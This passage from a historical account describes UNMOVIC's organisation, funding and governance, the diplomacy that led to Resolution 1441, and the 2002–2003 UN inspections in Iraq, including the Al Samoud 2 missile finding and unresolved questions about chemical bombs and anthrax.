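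Training was meant to give this mixed group a common standard. UNSCOM had briefed its chief inspectors for three days in Bahrain and left everyone else to learn in the field. UNMOVIC planned a first course of about four weeks, starting in July 2000. Blix outlined it in his first quarterly report, also issued as a *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000), on 1 June. Trainees would study the relevant weapons, the law and politics of the inspections, health and safety, Iraq's history and culture, and UNSCOM's experience. In the plan, Blix had listed technical subjects (weapons technology, civilian industry and monitoring techniques) and cultural ones (national sensitivities and the handling of adversarial situations). Trevor Findlay, a Canadian verification specialist, later explained the cultural training in *Looking Back*, in Arms Control Today, as a response to the charge that UNSCOM had been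 insensitive.

### Separating inspection from analysis

At UNSCOM, the people who prepared and led inspections also assessed the findings. They had the advantage of knowing the sites first-hand, but they were so busy, particularly after 1994, that they had little time to absorb outside information or study any question in depth. UNMOVIC gave this as its reason for separating inspection from assessment. It did not suggest that UNSCOM's inspectors had been biased in judging their own findings.

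The two new divisions had the same set of units, covering biological weapons, chemical weapons, missiles and multidisciplinary work. Planning and Operations would propose sites, objectives and dates, choose each team's members and run the centre in Baghdad. Analysis and Assessment would combine the teams' findings with import records, satellite images and other information, and suggest further sites. Its head would also draft the quarterly report to the Council and compile the list of unresolved disarmament issues, so the division had a large part in framing the questions on which sanctions relief would depend.

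Blix also lengthened the chain of command. UNSCOM's chief inspectors and the head of its Baghdad office had reported directly to the Executive Chairman. In UNMOVIC, they would normally report through the head of Planning and Operations, although the head of the Baghdad centre could still go directly to Blix on especially important matters. The change reduced the freedom of individual chief inspectors, on whom UNSCOM had depended heavily, and made one division head answerable for all the fieldwork.

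UNMOVIC expected staff to rotate between the divisions, so that analysts would know the sites and inspectors would know how others used their data. The rotation failed when inspections began, because the field teams and the report-writers needed experienced people at the same time. The inspectors later described a "tug of war" over them. UNMOVIC had also decided to appoint chief inspectors only from its headquarters staff, which narrowed the choice further. The inspectors thought the problem might have gone away as people on the roster gained experience.

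### From a tip to an inspection

A hypothetical case shows how Blix meant the parts to work together. Suppose a defector tells a government that a warehouse near Baghdad contains undeclared fermenters. Blix expected defectors to go to governments rather than to UNMOVIC, and he said this made intelligence valuable. The government could give the report to him or to the Office for Outside Information, a unit within the Division of Information. Nobody else at UNMOVIC was supposed to accept intelligence. Blix had the impression that UNSCOM had let it in through many "inlets", with different groups handling what arrived.

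The official in charge of the office would first judge whether the report was credible. Blix thought that almost as much disinformation as valid information was in circulation, and he wanted a professional with "a critical eye". The official could compare the report with press coverage and with the satellite images, import notifications and archives held by the same division. He could also go back to the government and ask what a detail meant. Under Blix's rule, the government had to agree before anyone else saw the report, even a biologist whose opinion the official needed. This rule was stricter than Blix's own plan, under which the Executive Chairman decided who else needed to know.

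If the tip held up, Blix would ask the government that had supplied it whether an inspection might expose its source. Once the government agreed, Planning and Operations would set an objective and a date, assemble a team and propose a chief inspector for Blix to appoint. Only those who needed the details would have them, so the team could arrive at the warehouse without notice. The team would send a written report to New York through the head of the Baghdad centre, and would do so immediately if Iraq refused entry. Analysts would compare what the team had found with everything else in the database. The result might appear in the next quarterly report, but the government that had supplied the tip would get nothing in return.

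In practice the flow of information could not be entirely one-way. Blix accepted that he would have to tell intelligence services what interested him, which could reveal what UNMOVIC did not know. He also pointed out a difference from the IAEA, whose agreements with states required it to keep their information confidential. UNMOVIC had no such agreement with Iraq and reported to the members of the Security Council, including the governments most likely to supply intelligence. A government that had named a warehouse could also watch whether inspectors went there. Because UNMOVIC needed that government's consent, the government could in principle make an alarming claim and then prevent UNMOVIC from checking it.

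The rule would have prevented some of the practices that damaged UNSCOM, such as Ritter's exchanges with Israeli analysts, but not the hidden antenna that Gellman described, because in his account UNSCOM had not knowingly handed anything over. UNMOVIC protected itself against that kind of operation by employing its own staff and buying its own equipment.

According to a press report that Global Policy Forum reproduced, France hoped that Blix would add a further safeguard, a team inside UNMOVIC to test foreign intelligence so that no government could manipulate the inspectors. Blix gave the task to the new office, under a single official. In June 2000 he had not yet appointed the official, and he said he did not want any intelligence until he had.

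### Iraqi oil money

Like UNSCOM since 1996, UNMOVIC received 0.8% of the revenue from the oil that Iraq sold under UN control. Each billion dollars of sales produced $8 million, so a cash budget the size of UNSCOM's, $25–30 million a year, would have needed sales of between $3 billion and $4 billion a year. Blix had to submit an annual budget for approval through the Secretary-General, but unlike Ekéus in the early 1990s, he did not have to ask individual governments for money.

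Ekéus considered the two inspectorates identical in that neither had received money from the regular UN budget. UNSCOM after 1996 and UNMOVIC were both funded by oil money, but UNSCOM went on relying on seconded staff, whereas UNMOVIC paid salaries. UNMOVIC also bought its own instruments, so it could train people in advance on the equipment they would use in Iraq. It set up its own screening laboratory and a network of outside laboratories, which Blix had planned to accredit according to their capabilities.

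The Amorim panel had asked for a long-term, adequate and independent source of funding. Oil money made UNMOVIC more independent of donors but tied it to the sanctions system. The Council renewed the oil-for-food programme only six months at a time, and Iraq had refused such oil sales before. If the sales had stopped, under Resolution 1284 Iraq would still have owed the full cost of the inspections, but UNMOVIC would have had to find a way to collect it.

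### What the College could do

The College of Commissioners had 16 appointed members, plus Blix as chair. Ten came from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Finland, Germany, India, Japan, Nigeria, Senegal and Ukraine, five came from the permanent members of the Security Council, and the sixteenth was an official of the UN's disarmament department. Three had been UNSCOM commissioners, and none came from an Arab country. Jayantha Dhanapala explained in the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Under-Secretary-General for Disarmament* (2000) that early inquiries had suggested an independent Arab expert might not be available, and that some governments' proposals had not suited the balance the UN wanted.

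Commissioners served "in their individual capacity" and for no fixed term. Dhanapala stressed that the UN Secretariat had found nine of them itself, without waiting for governments to nominate them. But all five commissioners from the Security Council's permanent members held posts in their own governments or state agencies. Rice's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* lists Robert Einhorn as an assistant secretary in the US State Department, Paul Schulte as an official at the British defence ministry, Thérèse Delpech as a director at France's Atomic Energy Commission, and the Russian and Chinese members as foreign ministry officials. A later UNMOVIC list, which covers meetings up to May 2003, shows that the American, British and Chinese commissioners had each been replaced by someone from the same country. In practice, these seats appear to have belonged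 to countries. UNMOVIC conceded that individual members expressed some national views and concerns.

Resolution 1284 required Blix to consult the College on each quarterly report, so it had to meet at least every three months. His staff drafted the report, he took it to the College, and it then went through the Secretary-General to the Council. The first meeting was on 23 and 24 May 2000. Blix invited the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the worldwide ban on chemical weapons, to send observers. The members discussed recruitment, training, operating procedures and the monitoring of Iraq's imports, and commented on the report. They also said a new baseline was needed first, a point Blix later repeated in public.

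UNSCOM had also had commissioners, so the College was less new than it looked. The earlier group met only twice a year, but some of its members took part in inspections in Iraq, and they also met informally without the chairman and drafted their own advice to him. UNMOVIC's commissioners met four times a year and had a formal right to see reports, but Blix chaired their meetings, and an official in his office supplied the draft agenda and recorded their conclusions. Rice described UNSCOM's commissioners as mainly technical experts and noted that the new body included several career diplomats. When reporters asked about this, Dhanapala answered that half of the 16 had technical qualifications and that the level of expertise had not fallen. McMahon nevertheless reported that the College had fewer technical experts than its predecessor, and members from a much wider range of countries.

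The Security Council asked the College of Commissioners only for advice, and nothing in Resolution 1284 required the College's consent to a report, an appointment or an inspection. In the plan, the Executive Chairman had "authority and overall control" of operations and answered to the Security Council. Blix told reporters on his first day that he would make all the final decisions. In June he said that UNMOVIC was "not operating by voting", and that this applied to the College too. Some accounts give the College far more power than it had. In *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, the Iraq Inquiry wrongly wrote that UNMOVIC "was to be controlled by a College of Commissioners". The mistake may come from the Amorim panel's discussion of a stronger body with general oversight, an idea the Council did not adopt.

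The College had no control, but it could still have influence. Blix hoped that people from the five permanent members would talk more freely there than in the Council, and that any consensus they reached would make agreement in the Council easier. UNMOVIC later called the College an "informal sounding board" below the level of the Council. If Blix ignored a strong objection from the Russian or American commissioner, he could expect that country's ambassador to raise it again.

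### Expertise, toughness and Russia's complaint

Critics thought the Council had given up too much to make inspections acceptable. A report of a policy forum at the Washington Institute argued that the Council had limited UNMOVIC's independence and would now concentrate on supervising the Executive Chairman "rather than controlling Iraq". It also described pressure on Blix from Council members who wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced specialists out.

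The criticism about supervision is partly right, because each approval the Council reserved for itself gave governments another chance to bargain. But the Council had less control over day-to-day work. Blix appointed the staff, chose what to inspect and could take an urgent problem straight to the Council.

Critics concerned about lost experience could cite Blix's own plan, which showed that about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. Those who remained on government contracts had to compete for the new posts. But Blix said most of the departures had followed the collapse of the inspections at the end of 1998, a year before the Council created UNMOVIC. The new rules did not cause that loss, though they did not make it easier to reverse. Blix refused some governments' demands for a "clean slate" because he wanted to keep people who remembered the earlier work. UNMOVIC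 later estimated that it had kept perhaps a third of its predecessor's experienced staff.

It was harder to judge on paper whether UNMOVIC would be tough enough. Blix promised not to provoke, harass or humiliate Iraq, which his critics could take as a sign of the old IAEA's caution. But he added that UNMOVIC, not Iraq, would decide what was humiliating. In the plan he insisted on inspections without notice and wrote that their credibility would "increase decisively with decreases in lead times". He reminded reporters that an IAEA team had been in one of the early stand-offs, when Iraq trapped inspectors in a car park. He attributed the IAEA's calmer reputation to the style of a permanent international staff.

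Ekéus pointed out that a chairman who avoided searching undeclared sites would have few problems to report, which would look like good cooperation. In his experience, such searches had caused nearly all the confrontations with Iraq, while routine monitoring had caused few quarrels. Avoiding them was tempting because reports of cooperation could lead to the suspension of sanctions. Blix's plan included an officer to look for weaknesses in UNMOVIC's performance, but that officer reported to the chairman. The commissioners could object to a lax approach but had no power to order a search. Much would depend on Blix's judgement and on whether governments were paying attention. He seemed aware of the danger, and said that an inspectorate whose work was "cosmetic" would have no credibility.

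Russia had the opposite objections. The Council approved the plan on 13 April, a week after receiving it, and Fowler (2000), in *Letter dated 13 April 2000 from the President of the Security Council*, added only that members looked forward to consultations on carrying it out. The next day the Russian foreign ministry issued a statement, which Lavrov (2000) sent to Annan in *Letter dated 14 April 2000 from the Permanent Representative*. The ministry criticised the plan for lacking "a significant political component" that could prevent clashes with Iraq. It also complained that Blix had not set out clear procedures for inspections, sampling and flights, had said nothing about agreeing them with Baghdad, and had overrated the experience of UNSCOM's staff. It opposed any return to "Butler's working methods".

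According to Blix, Russia wanted a special group of political advisers inside UNMOVIC to deal with friction between inspectors and Iraq. He refused, but promised to employ senior advisers who understood the thinking in Washington, Moscow, Beijing and elsewhere. If they disagreed, he would rely on his own judgement. He also saw no room to negotiate inspection procedures with Iraq, because the Council had already laid down the inspectors' rights. Iraq could suggest practical details, such as where its escorts should meet a team or when inspectors should telephone them. His position on procedures was reasonable, since a state that has to agree to them can use them to delay inspections.

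Russia was right, however, that the plan left the procedures open. Rice (2000), in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, thought the plan was approved quickly partly because Blix had worded it carefully, emphasising rights the Council had already granted and saying little about specific inspection procedures or the remaining disarmament tasks. Rice expected the disputes to return once the details appeared. Russia accepted that the plan was in line with the resolution but reserved its final assessment until it saw the details. Blix intended to work out the procedures over the summer with advice from the College, whose commissioners included Yuriy Fedotov, a department head in the Russian foreign ministry.

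## Preparing without access and Resolution 1441, 2000–2002

Two days after the Security Council approved Blix's plan in April 2000, Tariq Aziz told reporters that the new commission "means nothing to us", according to Agence France-Presse's *Iraq Rejects Resumption* (2000). UNMOVIC had the legal right to enter any building in Iraq without notice, but Iraq controlled who crossed its borders, and the Council relied on sanctions to persuade it to admit the inspectors. They did not enter Iraq until November 2002, more than two and a half years after Blix took office.

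### Why Iraq refused

Aziz had given Iraq's main reasons the day after the Council adopted Resolution 1284, in a statement that Disarmament Diplomacy reprinted. Iraq demanded an end to sanctions, but the resolution offered only a suspension, on what he called "complicated, long and vague conditions". France had made a similar complaint about vague conditions. Aziz also complained that the Council had ignored the no-fly zones. According to a press report reproduced by Global Policy Forum, Baghdad also expected the United States to keep controlling Iraq's finances even after sanctions ended.

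In February 2000 Iraq's vice-president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, added a charge of espionage, saying "we rejected spies entering under such cover". Rice noted in *Iraq Again Rejects 1284 While Pressures Build on Sanctions* that Ramadan spoke during a visit by a Russian envoy who had reportedly come to argue for acceptance. An Iraqi foreign ministry official was milder, telling CNN that a compromise would require the Council to talk to Iraq.

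By August 2001, according to UNMOVIC's *Sixth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001), Iraq maintained that it had met all its disarmament obligations and that there was "no ground for inspection". Iraq also held that its accusers had to prove the weapons existed. Blix had answered this argument in his June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today. He said that the presumption of innocence belongs to criminal trials, whereas inspections are meant to create confidence, and that Iraq had the documents and the people to do so. He cited South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons and then offered IAEA inspectors any document or site they asked for.

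Iraq had little reason to hurry, since it could already sell as much oil as it liked under UN control. McMahon (2001) reported that Blix thought Iraq also expected the remaining restrictions to crumble. Blix had nothing to bargain with. He said the Council had not asked him to "sell the resolution" and that he was not entitled to "give any discount on it".

Several governments on the Council were in no hurry either. In August 2000 Blix planned to report that UNMOVIC was "now in a position to start activities in Iraq". The American, Russian, Chinese and French members of the College suggested the weaker claim that it "could plan and commence" preparatory activities there. According to the Arms Control Association's *UNMOVIC Releases Modified Readiness Report*, they apparently feared that the original wording would push a divided Council into a debate it was not ready for. The College could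 only advise, but Blix changed the text. He did not report that UNMOVIC was ready for its full tasks until May 2001, in a document summarised in the United Nations library catalogue.

### Preparing from New York

To avoid paying a full inspectorate to sit idle, Blix hired a core staff at once and planned to call up others from a roster only when inspections began. UNMOVIC's *Third quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000) lists 43 core staff and 23 people on the roster. A year later, the *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) lists 46 core staff and 180 people on the roster, most of whom had completed their training by June 2001. The core staff grew faster in 2002, partly because in May the Council assigned UNMOVIC to check oil-for-food contracts against a new list of goods with possible military uses, starting with about 2,000 contracts on hold.

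Each basic training course after the first took between 52 and 59 people. Governments in France, Austria, Canada, Switzerland and elsewhere hosted the courses. UNMOVIC later added specialised courses on missiles, dual-use biological equipment and remote cameras, and sent a newsletter to everyone on the roster because they might wait a long time to be called up. In UNMOVIC's *Fourth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001), Blix pointed out that independence meant extra work, because UNMOVIC had given up borrowed staff and equipment and had to do the recruiting and training that governments used to do. He put off the largest expenses, such as helicopter contracts and hiring for the field.

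UNMOVIC had almost no information of its own about Iraq after December 1998. In 2001 it began buying commercial satellite images, which made it less dependent on pictures from the United States and other governments. Its analysts compared the new images with about 15,000 older ones to find changes at sites that UNSCOM had monitored, and drew site plans for future inspection teams. Blix noted that Iraq had reportedly rebuilt missile factories bombed in 1998, but satellite images could not show what was happening under the roofs.

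The analysts' largest task was an inventory of unresolved disarmament issues. UNSCOM had left more than a million documents, spread among its sections. The new staff went back to the original declarations, inspection reports and supplier records instead of simply adopting UNSCOM's conclusions. They then grouped related gaps into clusters, because the importance of one gap can depend on others. Missing missile fuel, for instance, is more worrying if missiles are missing too. In February 2001 the College asked the staff to say how significant each issue was and how Iraq might resolve it. The inventory had to stay provisional until inspectors could establish a new baseline in Iraq. By August, Blix expected some of the old issues to prove minor, but he could not say whether new ones had arisen since 1998.

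The College also tried to settle when the time limits in Resolution 1284 would begin, the main topic of its November 2000 meeting. Blix had argued against starting the 60-day period when the first inspector arrived, but a later start would make Iraq wait longer for any suspension of sanctions. The commissioners agreed only to continue the discussion. In August 2001 they still differed on what "cooperation" and "key remaining disarmament tasks" meant, and the staff noted their views.

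### The talks of March to August 2002

Blix took part in a meeting between Annan and the Iraqi foreign minister, Naji Sabri, in March 2002. Iraq submitted questions about UNMOVIC, which Blix answered in May, according to UNMOVIC's *Ninth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). He wanted to agree on practical matters, such as landing sites and escorts, before any inspector travelled, to avoid needless disputes in the first weeks.

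UNMOVIC's *Tenth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) describes how the talks stalled in Vienna in July. Iraq wanted the two sides to review UNSCOM's work together and agree on what remained unresolved. This was understandable, since Iraq would then know what the Council expected before it admitted inspectors. But it would also have given Iraq a say in defining its own remaining obligations, and committed the inspectors to a position before they had seen a single site. UNMOVIC refused, because Resolution 1284 required it to draw up the list of unresolved issues after starting work in Iraq. It did present two examples, missile fuel that Iraq said it had destroyed and warheads for 122 mm rockets, and promised to show Iraq the draft list for comment.

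On 1 August Sabri invited Blix's experts to Baghdad for the same joint review. Annan replied that Iraq should accept the Council's sequence of steps and send a formal invitation. When Sabri next wrote, on 15 August, he did neither.

### Why Iraq changed its mind

On 12 September President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that the world had to confront Iraq's defiance. Four days later Sabri wrote to Annan that inspectors could return without conditions.

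UNMOVIC's design probably does not explain why Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002. Blix had hoped in 2000 that the design would reassure Iraq, which he guessed was watching to see whether the new body would be truly international. Iraq's questions in March 2002 also suggest some interest in how UNMOVIC would work. But Aziz had dismissed the plan as soon as the Council approved it, and Iraq still refused in August 2002 after three rounds of explanation, with no change to the design between then and its acceptance the following month.

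The threat of war fits the dates much better. In January 2002 Bush named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil". According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam Hussein began to understand his danger only then. He still held out for a promise on sanctions, against the advice of Aziz and Sabri. That August, Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in the Endowment's *Iraq* (2002) that only a credible military threat would get inspectors back into the country, and proposed that a multinational force accompany them. Iraq gave way a few weeks later, although nobody had created such a force.

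Other pressures contributed. Annan thanked Arab governments in particular for persuading Iraq, though they may have done so partly by pointing to the danger of war. Iraq's hope that sanctions would collapse had also faded after the Council revised them in May, but it kept refusing to readmit inspectors for months afterwards. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Saddam had sought relief from sanctions by appearing to cooperate. He had that motive throughout, so it does not explain why he agreed in September.

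The evidence suggests that the threat of force was the main reason Iraq readmitted inspectors, although this conclusion rests more on timing than on any record of Saddam's decision. UNMOVIC's redesign probably mattered more to other governments than to Iraq, because Russia and the Arab states could press Iraq to accept an inspectorate they were willing to defend.

Mathews made her argument conditional on the United States renouncing an attack for as long as inspections were working, and on Iraq believing that commitment. Otherwise Iraq would have no reason to comply and would want to keep any weapons it had.

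### From the Vienna arrangements to a new resolution

Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, met an Iraqi team led by General Amir al-Saadi in Vienna on 30 September and 1 October. Iraq handed over its overdue declarations of dual-use items and accepted immediate access to "sensitive" sites. The eight presidential sites remained under the special procedures of 1998. On 8 October Blix and ElBaradei set out their understanding of the arrangements in a letter. Inspectors would decide how many people to send to a site, would announce a visit to an undeclared site only on arrival, and could use encrypted communications. According to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002), Iraq's two replies confirmed most of these but did not cover every point.

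Russia wanted the inspectors to return to Iraq at once. The United Nations' *Summary of the Security Council Debate on Iraq* (2002) shows that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, also urged a return as soon as possible. The United States and Britain wanted a stronger resolution first, and the Council negotiated for about seven weeks. Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* describes the resolution as a compromise, after France and Russia objected that the original draft set too low a threshold for military action.

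The Council adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November under Chapter VII. The table summarises its main provisions, based on the text in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002).

| Paragraph | Provision | Effect on the inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Iraq is in "material breach" but has "a final opportunity to comply" | A new failure could have consequences well beyond continued sanctions |
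| 3 | Iraq must declare all its weapons programmes within 30 days, along with its other chemical, biological and nuclear programmes | Inspectors would have a current account to check |
| 4 | False statements or omissions, and failure to cooperate, are a further material breach | The Council would assess each reported case |
| 5 | Inspectors may interview anyone in private, in Iraq or abroad, and help families travel | Iraq could no longer insist on having an observer present |
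| 5 | Inspections must resume within 45 days, with an update to the Council 60 days later | UNMOVIC had firm dates at last |
| 6 | The letter of 8 October binds Iraq | Iraq's incomplete replies no longer mattered legally |
| 7 | Presidential sites are open on the same terms as all others | The 1998 procedures lapsed |
| 7 | Inspectors may freeze movement around a site and demand the names of weapons staff | Iraq would find it harder to remove material or hide experts |
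| 11–12 | Blix and ElBaradei must report obstruction or non-compliance at once, and the Council must then meet | A report could begin a debate about war |

Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the power to interview people outside Iraq, but that power was limited. Iraq had to let its scientists leave, but a frightened scientist could still refuse to go.

An early draft of Resolution 1441 would have allowed any permanent member to ask for a place on any inspection team, which would have undone much of Blix's effort to separate inspectors from governments. The final text included neither this provision nor armed inspections, and Mexico's ambassador, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, welcomed both omissions. The Council still asked states to recommend sites to visit and people to interview, but the inspectors would report the results to the whole Council.

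Resolution 1441 offered Iraq no new way to get sanctions lifted. In it, the Council only recalled an earlier resolution that, in Lavrov's view, implied sanctions would eventually end.

### Fifteen votes and two readings

All 15 members voted for Resolution 1441, including Syria and the three permanent members that had abstained in 1999. The record of the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002) shows that the members did not agree on what would happen if Iraq failed to comply.

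The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity". He said the Council would discuss any further breach, which in his view a member state could also report. But if the Council then failed to act decisively, he said, the resolution did not stop any state from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions. Greenstock gave the same assurance about automaticity and promised a discussion, though not a second vote. Before the Council voted on the resolution, UN News' *Security Council discusses latest draft resolution on Iraq, plans further talks* (2002) had quoted Greenstock as saying that the sponsors would deal with any non-compliance "in the second stage".

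Most of the others who addressed the point took the second stage to mean a decision by the Council. Aguilar Zinser said that force would need the Council's "prior explicit authorization", and Ireland's ambassador said that any further action was for the Council to decide. The French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, welcomed a two-stage process under the Council's control. Russia and China insisted that only the heads of the two inspectorates could report a violation. Syria said the sponsors had assured it that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext to attack Iraq.

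The resolution's wording did not settle whether the use of force required a second Council decision. In paragraph 12 the Council promised to meet "in order to consider the situation", but did not say that it had to decide anything. It warned of "serious consequences" without naming them or authorising anyone to impose them. In the preamble it also recalled the 1990 resolution that had authorised force over Kuwait, which gave the sponsors a basis for their argument. Members' statements to one another before and after the vote supported the critics more than the sponsors, but the sponsors had kept any explicit requirement for a second decision out of the text. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British government itself was still discussing the resolution's legal effect after the vote.

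Resolution 1441 put Blix in a harder position than Resolution 1284 had. Under Resolution 1284, an unfavourable report would have kept sanctions in place. Now the United States might treat such a report as grounds for war, while other Security Council members would treat it as the start of a debate.

Sabri wrote on 13 November that Iraq would deal with the resolution. Blix and ElBaradei flew to Baghdad five days later with an advance team of about 30, who began restoring the old inspection centre at the Canal Hotel. UNMOVIC now had 73 core staff and 267 people on its roster. Its first 11 inspectors landed on 25 November and prepared to start work on 27 November, almost four weeks before the deadline.

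## The inspections of November 2002 to March 2003

UNMOVIC carried out its first inspection in Iraq on 27 November 2002 and its last on 17 March 2003. Demetrius Perricos, who took over from Blix later in 2003, told the UN Security Council's *5710th meeting* (2007) that UNMOVIC had made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which were new to the inspectors. The teams found some leftovers from before 1991 and a new missile that exceeded the Council's range limit. They found no evidence that Iraq had continued or restarted its chemical or biological weapons programmes, and no significant stocks of banned items from the old ones. The IAEA made 237 inspections and found no sign of a nuclear weapons programme.

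### From choosing a site to writing the report

For about the first six weeks, UNMOVIC mostly sent teams to sites Iraq had declared, to record what had changed since 1998. From mid-January it followed up leads from documents, earlier visits and intelligence services, and returned to the most important sites. Findlay describes these two phases in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. Teams averaged eight inspectors, though some had two and others 40. Missile teams made 30% of the visits, biological teams 28%, chemical teams 22% and mixed teams the rest.

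Teams arrived without notice. At a large site, a helicopter could watch the roads in case anyone tried to drive material away. Iraqi officials known as minders accompanied the inspectors. The minders sometimes outnumbered the inspectors five to one, until Iraq agreed in January to send about one per inspector.

UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) describes what inspectors did on site. They established what each building was for and what it contained. They checked the tags that UNSCOM had put on equipment, attached new tags and seals, took samples, noted where cameras might go and asked the staff about past and present work. At some sites they used ground-penetrating radar to look for buried equipment or underground rooms. They also visited many ordinary businesses. According to UN News' *3 more Iraqi missiles destroyed under UN supervision*, biological teams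 visited an orange and grape drink factory one day in March, presumably because food plants often have dual-use equipment.

By late February the teams had collected more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples. UNMOVIC had screened three quarters of them in its Baghdad laboratory, and the results matched Iraq's declarations. Each team reported to New York, where analysts compared its findings with Iraq's six-monthly declarations about dual-use sites. This comparison exposed problems that a single visit might have missed. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), dated 6 March, reported almost 500 missile-related imports for which Iraq had not properly identified the supplier. Iraq often gave the source as the "local market" when the item had plainly come from abroad.

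UNMOVIC never had more than about 100 inspectors in Iraq at once. It opened a field office in the northern city of Mosul in January but had to leave the country before it could open another in Basra. Its teams visited only seven sites in the southern third of Iraq, so the results are much stronger for the centre and north than for the south.

### What the inspectors found

On 16 January a chemical team found 12 empty 122 mm rocket warheads at an ammunition depot about 170 km southwest of Baghdad. They were of a type Iraq had built to carry chemical agents. The bunker they were in was fairly new, so someone must have moved them there within the past few years. Iraq said it had overlooked them in 1991 among a batch of about 2,000. Blix accepted this was possible, but told the Council they might also be "the tip of a submerged iceberg". Iraq then searched its other depots and reported four more,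 and inspectors found another two.

Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists the other finds. The table gives the main ones.

| Item | Where it came from | State when the inspectors left |
|---|---|---|
| 18 empty chemical warheads | Inspectors found 14 and Iraq reported four | Destroyed |
| 14 artillery shells for mustard gas | UNSCOM had found them in 1997 and emptied four | Destroyed |
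| A litre or less of a mustard precursor | Inspectors found it | Destroyed |
| Two chambers for casting large solid-fuel rocket motors | Iraq had rebuilt them after UNSCOM had them destroyed | Destroyed |
| Eight pieces of chemical plant equipment | Iraq had repaired and reinstalled them, and declared this | Intact, although UNMOVIC had decided that they must go |
| Al Samoud 2 missiles | Iraq had built and declared them | Two thirds of the deployed missiles destroyed |

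Iraq had declared most of the important items, or UNSCOM had already recorded them. UNSCOM's record was similar, so this does not show that UNMOVIC's teams were poor at searching. In his *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003), delivered on 5 June, Blix pointed out that nearly all the weapons UNSCOM destroyed were ones that Iraq had declared or that lay at declared sites. UNSCOM made its major discoveries, above all the biological programme, by working through records, imports and contradictory statements. Neither inspectorate had made a significant find of weapons for many years, and as Blix said, Iraq had either destroyed the weapons or hidden them well.

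### The Al Samoud 2

Under the 1991 ceasefire terms, Iraq could keep ballistic missiles with a range of up to 150 km. Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2, a liquid-fuelled missile, while the inspectors were away, and its army already had some by early 2003. Iraq declared the missile and handed over the flight-test data. According to an article reproduced by Global Policy Forum, the missile flew farther than 150 km in 13 of 40 tests. The longest flight was 183 km.

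Iraq told Blix that the finished missile would have a range of less than 150 km, but the design gave reason to doubt this. Iraq had widened the missile to 760 mm, although UNSCOM had told it in 1994 to keep the diameter below 600 mm. Iraq also used engines from the SA-2 anti-aircraft missile, although UNSCOM had forbidden this in 1997, and had imported 380 of the engines despite the arms embargo.

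UNMOVIC's staff assessed the missile, and on 10 and 11 February Blix brought in experts from Britain, China, France, Germany, Ukraine and the United States. A Russian nominee could not attend. The experts concluded unanimously that both versions of the missile could exceed 150 km. They were judging the missile's capability, so the 27 shorter flights did little to help Iraq's case. A missile can fall short because it carries less fuel or a heavier load, or because something goes wrong, but a flight of 183 km shows it can travel that far.

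On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March. Iraq agreed and began on the day of the deadline. By 7 March it had destroyed 34, including four training missiles. Blix told the Council, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." The joint update of 17 March, published by the IAEA (2003), put the total at 72.

In June, however, Blix said that 50 of the 75 deployed missiles had been destroyed, which left 25. Arms Control Today noted the conflict with the daily count of 72 but did not resolve it. The most likely explanation is that the daily count included training missiles and others that the army had not deployed, while Blix's figure did not. The shortfall in engines was larger. Iraq had destroyed only five, and 326 remained when the inspectors left.

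The experts could not decide about a second missile, the solid-fuelled Al Fatah. It had exceeded the limit in eight of 33 tests and had reached 161 km, according to the Washington File (2003), a US government news service. UNMOVIC needed more data from Iraq but did not get it before the war.

The finding on the Al Samoud 2 missile was UNMOVIC's clearest result, because the limit was numerical, Iraq had supplied the measurements, and experts from governments that disagreed about much else reached the same answer. The violation was real but modest, and Iraq had not hidden the missile.

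### 6,500 bombs that existed on paper

Most of the dispute was about weapons that nobody could find. In 1998 an UNSCOM inspector opened a safe at Iraqi air force headquarters and found a record of the bombs dropped during the war with Iran, but Iraqi officials took it from her. Iraq gave the document to UNMOVIC after inspections resumed, and Blix explained its importance in *An Update on Inspection* (27 January 2003).

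Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the air force record showed 13,000. If the record was right, 6,500 bombs were unaccounted for, and they would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

Neither figure showed where any of the bombs were. Iraq might have kept them, or lost or destroyed them without a record, or the air force document might have been incomplete. Blix classed the 1,000 tonnes as "unaccounted for". In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (2003), he warned members not to "jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not rule out that possibility.

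The case on anthrax was stronger. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed all of it in 1991, but it had little evidence for either claim. In a 1999 document, it had acknowledged importing some 650 kg of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. When it resubmitted the document in December 2002, the table listing this import was missing and someone had renumbered the pages. That amount of media could have produced about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The renumbering suggested that Iraq had left out the table on purpose, which was a reason to distrust its account of the past but did not show that it had any anthrax in 2003.

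Blix told the Council in January that there were "strong indications" that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had kept some after supposedly destroying it. This was the closest he came to alleging that Iraq had a hidden weapon. In Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, an interview in June 2003, he said he had gone through the case with his scientists, decided that the evidence was "not compelling", and had not said that the anthrax existed.

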